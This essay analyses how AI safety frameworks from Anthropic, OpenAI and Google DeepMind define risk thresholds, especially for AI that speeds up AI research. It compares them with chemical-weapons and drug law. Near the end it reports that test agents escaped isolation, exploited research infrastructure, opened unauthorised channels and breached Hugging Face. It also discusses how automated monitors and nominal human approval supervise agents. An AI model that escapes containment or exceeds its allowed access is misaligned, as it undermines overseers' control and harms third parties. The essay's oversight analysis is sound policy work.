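The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and has it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, and it includes all such chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production".

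The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and where inspectors routinely go but do not limit the prohibition. Chlorine, which is used to purify drinking water, is not on any of them. Investigators from the treaty's implementing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, still held Syria's air force responsible for attacks that included the use of chlorine, and in 2021 member states suspended Syria's voting rights. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent that was also not on the schedules. The treaty's general definition already covered it, and member states agreed in 2019 to add agents of that type to the schedules.

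The definition did not prevent either attack. What it did was deny the attackers the excuse that their chemical was not on a list.

The weak point of the Chemical Weapons Convention has been its exceptions. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The treaty permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and states disagreed for years about whether that includes such gases. Member states decided only in 2021 that the exception does not cover spraying chemicals of this kind.

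A test based on intention is hard to apply to AI. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't intend anyone to attack a hospital, but the model can still help with an attack. The rule about types and quantities is more useful, because it lets inspectors judge intention by facts they can check. For a model, the comparable facts would be who has access, which safeguards are running and where the weights are.

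Another approach is to keep a list and extend it to anything similar. The World Anti-Doping Agency's Prohibited List names many drugs, and several of its categories also cover "other substances with a similar chemical structure or similar biological effect(s)". Sports authorities used a clause of this kind to ban athletes who had taken THG, a steroid designed to escape drug tests. No list named THG in 2003, but it was closely related to listed steroids.

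The clause was useless while THG was undetectable. Testers could detect THG only after a coach sent the US anti-doping agency a used syringe and a laboratory identified its contents. A safety framework can have the same problem if its wording covers a capability that its tests miss.

US courts have had to decide disputes over similarity in drug law. Under the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, a substance intended for human consumption is treated as a banned drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug and, as most courts read the law, it also has or is meant to have a similar effect. In 1992 a federal court in Colorado found this test too vague to apply to one drug, after experts had disagreed about whether its structure was similar. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in *McFadden v. United States* that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew either that the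 substance was controlled or what made it an analogue.

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 went further by dropping the comparison of chemical structures. It bans the supply of almost anything people take for its effect on the mind, so Parliament had to exempt alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines. A ban on AI systems that can find flaws in a hospital's network would need a similar exemption for the hospital's own security team.

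For developers, similarity of effect is the more useful part of these clauses, because a test of structural similarity still depends on technique and could miss a model with a completely new design. A framework could list known dangers, with a precise test for each, and also cover any other capability with a comparable effect. Staff would then have clear instructions in familiar cases, and a capability would not be permitted just because the list omitted it.

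### What the broader wording costs

Legal scholars have studied this trade-off as a choice between rules and standards. Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by whether the law's content is set before or after people act. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, because lawmakers have decided in advance what is too fast, whereas a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards. Rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so they are worth writing when the same situation occurs thousands of times. Standards suit situations that are rare or differ widely.

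On this reasoning, standards suit advanced AI because a few companies release a few models a year and each model is different. But Kaplow's argument assumes that a court, separate from the driver, will apply the standard, whereas developers judge their own compliance. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) similarly recommends that regulators start with broad principles, on condition that they closely oversee how developers apply them, and add specific rules as knowledge improves.

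Vagueness is a problem even for a developer that wants to comply. Anthropic's 2024 rewrite required its safeguards to withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" a model. In its report on how it met this standard, Anthropic acknowledged that there may be "multiple ways to reasonably interpret" it and that a precise target was difficult to identify, and explained which interpretation it had chosen. That was candid, but a company that can choose its interpretation after building its safeguards can choose one that they already satisfy.

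Testing also gets harder, and Anthropic has to rely on substitutes for the full project. In one, a model designs RNA sequences from a small set of measurements, and graders compare its work with that of 57 people from the field. Anthropic regards success on this task as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences. For Claude Opus 4.8, it used only automated tests of this sort, reasoning that a stronger model had already fallen short of the threshold.

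Assessing more capable models requires expert judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, agreed that the model probably did not meet the threshold, but found that this conclusion depended heavily on subjective evaluations. These may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The review also estimated that the people in the RNA test had 2 to 10 times the resources of the model, which was allowed a million tokens, worth about $50. Anthropic had disclosed no independent evaluation of this risk.

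In November 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 by having teams use it for demanding research projects on harmless stand-ins, such as viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants thought they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. Yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still showed poor judgement about what was new or important. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the threshold, but asked what higher number would have triggered it, which a threshold based on a test score would have specified in advance.

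Discretion can also make a commitment work better than following its text literally would. Thezvi no longer takes the thresholds literally. He expects a leading developer to find a way around a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to respond if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would still like companies to honour thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, because companies rushing to release a model are likely to rationalise.

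Warning levels could restore some of the precision that a broad threshold gives up. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* observes that Anthropic added protections in response to its novel-weapons threshold although the model had not reached it. The post proposes keeping such thresholds as red lines and adding levels below them, based on how far a model reduces each bottleneck. A developer could then state in advance what it will do when, for example, a model removes one of five bottlenecks.

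### Limits on risk

A developer could limit the amount of harm it will accept, as well as the capabilities. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines this option. A risk threshold might state that the probability of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. This is the most function-based wording because it covers the attackers, the safeguards and the defences as well as the model.

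Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose that criminals make N serious attempts on hospital networks each year, and that a model raises their success rate from 1% to 3%. The number of additional successful attacks is

N × (0.03 − 0.01).

If N is 200, the model adds four successful attacks a year. But nobody knows N well. If it could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000, the model could add between 0.4 and 40, and a company that wants to release the model can defend a figure near the bottom of that range.

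They therefore recommend using the two together. The company first decides how much risk is acceptable, uses that to set its capability thresholds, and then relies mainly on those thresholds for its decisions. They also think regulators should ultimately set the limits on risk. The method gives a developer a reason for placing a threshold where it does, and gives outsiders a way to dispute that choice. The low scores for risk tolerance in the study by Stelling and colleagues suggest that few developers have decided how much risk is acceptable.

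### A strong argument in place of a list

Developers can define safeguard requirements by function too. A developer can promise to make a safety case instead of listing the protections it must install. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI also turned to safety cases in 2026.

For models at the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic's policy recommends a "strong argument". Any combination of safeguards is acceptable if the argument succeeds, though the policy mentions some measures that will probably be needed, such as security at around level four of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND.

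A developer that promised only to install a list of filters has kept its promise even if somebody gets past all of them, but one that promised a strong argument for safety no longer has that argument. A safety case still has the problems of testing, though. Anthropic expects the first safety cases for sabotage by AI systems to rely heavily on what models cannot yet do, so they will be only as good as the tests of those capabilities.

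Older industries have used safety cases for decades, with mixed results. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain replaced many detailed rules for offshore platforms with a duty to submit a safety case, which the regulator must accept before an operator may start work. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe, so they had not looked hard for evidence that it wasn't.

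In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that a developer that judges its own argument can always persuade itself if the release matters enough. His summary of the new standard ends, "They decide what is a good argument." Nobody can show that a company broke a promise to convince itself, so in his view Anthropic's policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models.

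The objection conflates two changes that Anthropic made in February 2026. The company replaced lists of protections for future models with arguments, and it stopped binding itself to most of these requirements. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, notes that some of the current recommendations used to be unilateral commitments.

Whether a requirement is binding seems to matter more than whether it lists specific tools. Anthropic's requirement to withstand persistent misuse was already a standard, with seven criteria and no fixed set of tools, yet Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to develop better filters for dangerous content. Anthropic had to meet that standard, at least in its own judgement, before it could release a model with the capability. Without that condition, the standard would have given its staff much less reason to hurry.

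The current policy still contains commitments that Anthropic could violate. Anthropic commits to maintaining its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons, publishing Risk Reports on schedule, and showing the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees. Roughly once a year, it will have a third party check whether it followed the main procedures. That review will cover procedure and "not substantive outcomes", however, so Anthropic could pass it by publishing a poorly argued report on time.

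Outsiders can at least examine a published argument. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research, with access to some non-public material. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low, but METR's original review concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Such a finding can embarrass a company, but under Anthropic's policy an outside reviewer cannot stop a release.

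The February report also missed a route to misuse. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. In August, Anthropic disclosed the gap, found no clearly concerning misuse, and raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

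This would have been a plain breach from the first day under a rule that the filters must run on all traffic, but in a safety case it was a mistake in one of the premises, which the company could correct in its next report. A rule would not have revealed the gap sooner, though, because the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs.

A developer could combine the two by stating, before it tests a model, what would defeat its argument. It might specify that the argument fails if hired attackers get past the filters within 100 hours, if monitors miss any of 59 planted attacks, or if any group of users turns out to have unfiltered access. The developer could still base its argument on whatever safeguards work best, and outsiders would know which findings require it to stop.

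## Defining a limit on AI that speeds up AI research

Function-based definitions are hard to write for AI that speeds up AI research, because the result to prevent is a change in how fast a company's models improve, and companies already use their models for much of the work of improving them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic's policy gives AI research its own threshold because faster progress could very quickly bring on every other danger in the policy, including help with weapons.

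### Why a ban on self-improvement is hard to write

The simplest commitment, never to use AI to improve AI, would rule out what leading developers already do. Models write the code that trains their successors, produce training examples for them, and grade their answers during training. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic built to track AI's role in AI research and development. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human in the loop). At level 4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February, and none was at level 5.

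A developer could therefore ban only level 5. But suppose a model proposes a change to the training method, runs the experiments, writes up the results and recommends adopting the change. An employee then reads the summary and clicks "approve". The company has technically complied with the ban because a human made the decision, even though the human added nothing to it.

At the scale on which companies now use agents, most human approval would have to be of this kind. Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. A thousand people reviewing them full time would have had about half a second for each. The company instead runs every action through an automated monitor before the agent carries it out. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. This may be a sensible way to supervise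 30,000 agents, but it shows that agents can be called "supervised" when people review very little of their work. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes".

A developer could test whether reviewers' approval is more than nominal by planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many they reject. If they approve 18 out of 20 flawed proposals, their review provides little oversight. The developer could also record how often reviewers change a proposal and whether they spend long enough on each to have read it. A promise that people will stay in control of AI research would need some measure like these.

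A threshold based on the pace of progress avoids the problem, because the pace is the same whether or not somebody clicks "approve". But it does not measure how much control people have. A laboratory could improve its models slowly without anyone understanding how, or quickly with careful oversight. Anthropic's threshold is mainly about speed, so it addresses a different danger than a limit on unsupervised decisions would.

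### From a junior researcher to the pace of progress

In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, split the threshold in two, because replacing a junior employee and transforming the whole field call for different protections. Anthropic defined the lower level as the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. A model at that level required security against theft by non-state attackers, and a written case that the company had reduced the risk from models with goals of their own to an acceptable level. The upper level, a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, required at least security against theft by states.

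The job description was hard to test, although it seemed concrete. At first Anthropic could rule out both levels by showing that a model failed at a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once models could do such tasks, the company had to judge whether they could do the whole job. A junior researcher writes code, but also notices when an experiment has gone wrong and remembers what a colleague said last week. A model can be far better than any junior researcher at writing code and still fail at the rest, so it may completely change a laboratory's work without replacing anyone.

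By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the automated tests no longer helped, because the model did well on most of them. According to the model's system card, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

At first, five of the 16 had suggested that the model could reach that level. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Critics objected that the company had followed up only with the people whose answers suggested the model could reach the threshold.

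Anthropic had a reason to follow up with the five, since some of them had given inconsistent answers. Someone who doubts that a model can handle a week-long task but thinks it could replace a researcher has probably misread one of the questions. But people can also give reassuring answers because they misread a question, and following up only on the worrying answers can reduce their number but not increase it. An employee may also find it awkward to defend an answer that would create work for the whole company. Anthropic could have avoided both problems by having an outsider interview all 16 again without seeing their first answers.

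Anthropic announced on 10 February that Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but conceded that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised when it released the previous model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the entry-level researcher criterion.

In version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold at the point where a model could fit two years' worth of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. This measured the danger more directly, because a company that advances twice as fast has half as long to notice and fix each new problem. It also removed the need to define what a junior researcher's work includes.

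Readers soon found that the new sentence could refer to a doubling in either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of the people who improve it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, specified the rate of improvement.

The choice mattered because, on the productivity reading, the company might have been at the threshold on the day version 3.0 took effect. In the survey on Opus 4.6, staff estimated that the model had increased their own productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, which is a doubling. In the changelog, the company describes the revisions in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications but accepts that the new definition of the threshold "involves some substantive changes".

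Anthropic still had a good argument for its choice. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power and have to wait for experiments to finish. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on a November 2026 investigation by METR in which users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR put the increase in the pace of progress at only about twofold. The two figures can be consistent. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes

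0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50

of the original time. Staff may also overrate their own gains, and METR found their reports hard to interpret.

Version 3.4, of 8 July, also specified that constant or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, the trend may continue. The threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", and the company admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

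### What a doubling means in numbers

The July text gives two ways to cross the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the text defines as within a factor of five. This test depends on what the models could do, so having a human approve their decisions would not avoid it.

The other way is for the rate of progress to double, with AI plausibly causing a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration likely if the trend continues. A footnote illustrates the doubling. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit three times as useful. Effective compute then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold in one normal year and 9 × 9 = 81-fold in two. A company progressing at double the rate achieves the 81-fold gain in one year.

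It may seem that double the rate should mean an 18-fold gain. But progress of this kind compounds, like interest. If the normal yearly gain is b and the actual gain is g, the rate of progress relative to normal is

r = ln g / ln b.

With b = 9, an 18-fold gain gives r ≈ 1.3, or just under 16 months of normal progress in one year. Reaching r = 2 would require an 81-fold gain.

The threshold depends heavily on the baseline. If the normal rate of progress is 15-fold a year instead of 9-fold, the threshold rises from 81-fold to 225-fold. In version 2.1, Anthropic had estimated that computing power grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, that better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and that techniques applied after initial training added another factor of 3. Together these made about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35², which the company rounded to 1,000-fold. The 9 in the newer text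 is only an illustration and leaves out the third factor, so it isn't directly comparable with the 35.

Since July, Anthropic has had to beat two baselines. One is the rate it would expect now without significant contributions from AI. The other is the fastest rate it has actually observed without such contributions, over at least three generations of models. With yearly gains like those in the example, the rule works as follows:

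| Situation | Expected gain without AI | Fastest past gain without AI | Actual gain | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown in computing power | 3-fold | 9-fold | 9-fold | No, only against the expected rate |
| The company buys far more computing power | 27-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | No, only against the past rate |
| AI speeds up otherwise normal progress | 9-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | Yes, against both |

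The first row is the case Anthropic excluded in July. The exclusion suits a threshold meant to detect an explosion in progress, but the situation would still carry risks. Under the formula, AI would be responsible for half of the progress. The company would depend heavily on AI, and staff might understand less and less of the work. Anthropic's separate threshold for AI systems that could commit sabotage may cover some of these risks.

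Someone also has to decide which past progress happened without significant help from AI. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in its August 2026 Risk Report that a speed-up in 2025 came from other factors. If so, the faster pace of 2025 belongs in the baseline, and the company would have to double that pace to reach the threshold. If AI had already contributed significantly by then, the baseline should be lower, and the company is closer to the threshold.

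### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw the line

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. This level measures productivity, which is the reading Anthropic later rejected for its own threshold. A model reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months.

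Google DeepMind's framework also distinguishes between helping AI researchers and replacing them. One level covers models that have substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. The other covers models that can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at a comparable total cost. An earlier version gave "2x" as an example of substantial acceleration, but DeepMind has since removed the figure.

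| Threshold | Work the AI can do | Speed-up in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replace all research scientists and engineers | 2 times |
| OpenAI, High | Act as a strong assistant to every researcher | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Act as a superhuman research scientist | 5 times |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | None stated | "Substantial" |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Replace any team working on AI | None stated |

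A fivefold speed-up is much further away than a twofold one. If the normal gain is 9-fold a year, a fivefold speed-up means a yearly gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. OpenAI attaches its most severe consequence, a halt to development until it has specified adequate safeguards, to this most distant level. The speed-up must also last several months, which adds a further delay. If "several" means three, OpenAI's models could gain 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the company had to conclude that they had crossed the line. The superhuman scientist criterion is meant to give an earlier warning, but OpenAI would have to recognise that a model met it.

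Removing the "2x" makes Google DeepMind's threshold more flexible and harder to hold the company to. If progress were 1.9 times as fast, the company could reasonably argue either that it had accelerated "substantially" or that it had not. A number gives outsiders something to calculate, although applying it still requires judgement, as Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows.

### How close Anthropic came

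In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold and was not close to replacing its researchers. In the public version of its August Risk Report, which covered its models as of 15 July, the company wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

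METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one set of figures in it implied a speed-up of 1.97, and considered "about 2" a more informative description than "less than 2". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

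METR then looked at the company's progress up to October. Most of what is public about the measurements is quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic combines its models' benchmark scores into an index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. It had found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

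The interval covers very different situations. In the policy's example, a rate of 1.5 corresponds to a 27-fold yearly gain, 1.9 to about 65-fold, and 2.8 to about 470-fold. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Adding recent models that Anthropic had not released raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, so someone outside the company who could test only its public models would have seen less acceleration. The index also has no natural unit, so ten points at the top of the scale may not represent as much progress as ten points lower down, and another index could show a different speed-up from the same models.

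Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared her colleagues' findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Outsiders can do little to check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the company in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work harder to check. A threshold on AI research is particularly hard to verify because the best evidence that a company has crossed it is often also the company's most valuable trade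 secret.

### The determination of 10 November 2026

Anthropic's clearest statements about the threshold appeared in documents it filed with the US securities regulator as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met. It reached this conclusion from its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not from observations of its current ones.

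In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic wrote that the model did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The two statements are compatible because the card assesses one model, while the filing assesses the direction of the company's research. Under the policy, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it comes to "observe or expect" a doubling. Including expectations is sensible because the research behind faster progress is finished by the time a benchmark shows it, so a company that waits for proof will act late. Version 2.1 also covered a "projected" acceleration.

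But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. The filing doesn't name the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR saw forecasts of this kind but could not publish them. Forecasters have also been wrong about this before. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

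Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy requires the company to state in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, but those appear only every three to six months. Investors therefore learned of the determination from a securities filing, where a misleading statement can bring legal liability, before Anthropic had published any report explaining it. If the pace of progress has doubled, a six-month gap between reports now covers as much progress as a year did before.

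### What crossing the line required

The determination did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy lists what the company plans to do at this threshold:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models;
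- systematically assess its models' behaviour and goals, partly by examining their internal workings;
- get its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes can together; and
- report on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert.

According to GovAI, Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list that the company updates. Under the policy, these are public goals against which Anthropic will grade its own progress, "not hard commitments". Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026. The records of AI development are the measure most relevant to nominal approval, because they would let the company see who or what is really making its decisions.

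The firmest new duty is to give at least one external reviewer a copy of certain Risk Reports with only the redactions the law requires. It applies when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewer, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company will ask the reviewer for public comments within 30 days.

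It is unclear whether the determination triggered this duty. Under the policy, a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. But a rate of progress describes a company's work over several generations of models, and Anthropic had just found that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic could have crossed the threshold without having any highly capable model. The commitments to delay development are slightly broader, since one covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". But they also depend on what rivals are doing, and Anthropic said in the filing only that it was "evaluating the implications".

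Under version 2.1, the same conclusion would have triggered much stricter requirements. A model at the upper level needed protection against theft by states at a minimum, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company could have lowered the requirement if a rival had passed the threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In version 3.4, Anthropic instead recommends that the industry have security at roughly that level and a strong argument that even malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

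Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that Anthropic's founders wrote to investors that developing AI safely might require slowing the growth of its capabilities, especially when AI is driving that growth. The policy allows the company to slow down.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

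Anthropic and Google DeepMind may really differ, because Anthropic may rely more on its agents or Google DeepMind may have other bottlenecks. But they also use different indices and baselines, and each company decides how much of an improvement to credit to AI, so a jump it attributes to computing power isn't counted. The 88% figure has the same weakness as a ban on unsupervised research, since a human who contributes one line to a change counts the same as one who designs it.

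Google DeepMind's account also changed within weeks. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. He used the term for AI that helps to build its successors, which is a much lower standard than AI that builds them alone. Progress may also have accelerated in those weeks. But because the company's threshold doesn't include a number, it can call AI a major factor in its progress without having to decide whether it has crossed that threshold.

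### Learning, or a line that moves

Critics can make a good case that Anthropic raised the threshold as its models approached it. In 2025 the lower threshold was the ability to replace a single junior researcher, while one of the two current ways to meet the threshold requires models to replace the entire research staff. Anthropic removed the junior researcher threshold two weeks after Opus 4.6 was judged to fall below it on the basis of a disputed survey. In both of its 2026 clarifications, Anthropic then chose the reading that is harder to meet. In April it chose overall progress instead of productivity as the measure, and in July it excluded constant or slowing progress. The July change came one week before the date on which METR considers the company's models to have plausibly crossed the threshold.

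Anthropic's defenders can reply that each revision corrected a real fault. The description of a junior researcher measured the wrong thing, "two years of progress" was ambiguous, and a steady pace is different from a runaway one. Anthropic explained the changes publicly, and readers had prompted the April change. Removing the lower threshold also spared the company little work at the time, because it already had the required security and had published a sabotage report that served much the same purpose as the required safety case.

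The best evidence for this reading is that Anthropic eventually declared the threshold met. It had excuses to wait, since METR's estimate was still slightly below 2, the newest model had not crossed the threshold by itself, and most of the researchers who had studied the July data thought the company was still below it. A company that was only trying to keep the threshold out of reach would have used those excuses.

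That evidence would be stronger if the declaration had placed a greater burden on Anthropic. By November, the threshold no longer required the company to have security that could withstand state attackers before it continued, and securities law gave it a reason to disclose what it knew. The changes in wording seem mostly to reflect learning, because they brought the definition closer to the danger and did not prevent the company from crossing the threshold. Anthropic weakened the framework in February, when it turned the strictest requirements into recommendations. It could have corrected the definition and kept those requirements, but it did not want to be bound when its rivals were not, a competitive concern unrelated to how self-improvement should be defined.

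## What OpenAI did when a model may have reached its highest danger level

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a halt in development at its Critical level, whereas Anthropic's policy did not require Anthropic to stop when it crossed its threshold for AI research. In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its rule for the first time, to a model called Astra.

### What the framework required

The halt at the Critical level lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. The framework lists security practices and example safeguards only for High, the level below, so the company still had to write a standard for Critical.

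The rules are weaker for a model that only might be Critical. OpenAI promised extra safeguards during development for any model it forecasts will reach that level, and promised to start work on safeguards before making a formal finding, but it did not promise to halt. If OpenAI suspects a model is Critical, it can therefore write the missing standard before making the finding and avoid having to halt.

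### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, before OpenAI warned about Astra, agents running on a different unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the agents first exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's shared research infrastructure and set up unauthorised communication channels.

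OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards, the protections on the versions that customers use, as part of its testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Testers do this because refusals would hide what an attacker might get out of the model. OpenAI later ran its own tests and concluded that the production safeguards would have prevented the breach.

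This is a basic weakness of rules centred on release. A model is most dangerous with its safeguards off, which is how it runs inside the company before release, while testers try as hard as they can to make it attack things. The framework's High-level safeguards against misuse and misalignment are required only before release or large-scale internal use, so they don't cover test runs. OpenAI's framework for Californian and European law, published two months before the breach, covers released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight.

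The halt at Critical applies during development, but it would not have helped either. OpenAI had not designated any model Critical by July, and a developer normally learns that a model is Critical by running tests like ExploitGym. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Protections for testing have to be in place before anyone knows how capable a model is, so they need a trigger other than measured capability, such as whether the model can run code.

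OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging but not a fair test, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring in response to this incident.

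### From suspicion to a pause

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests and from expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

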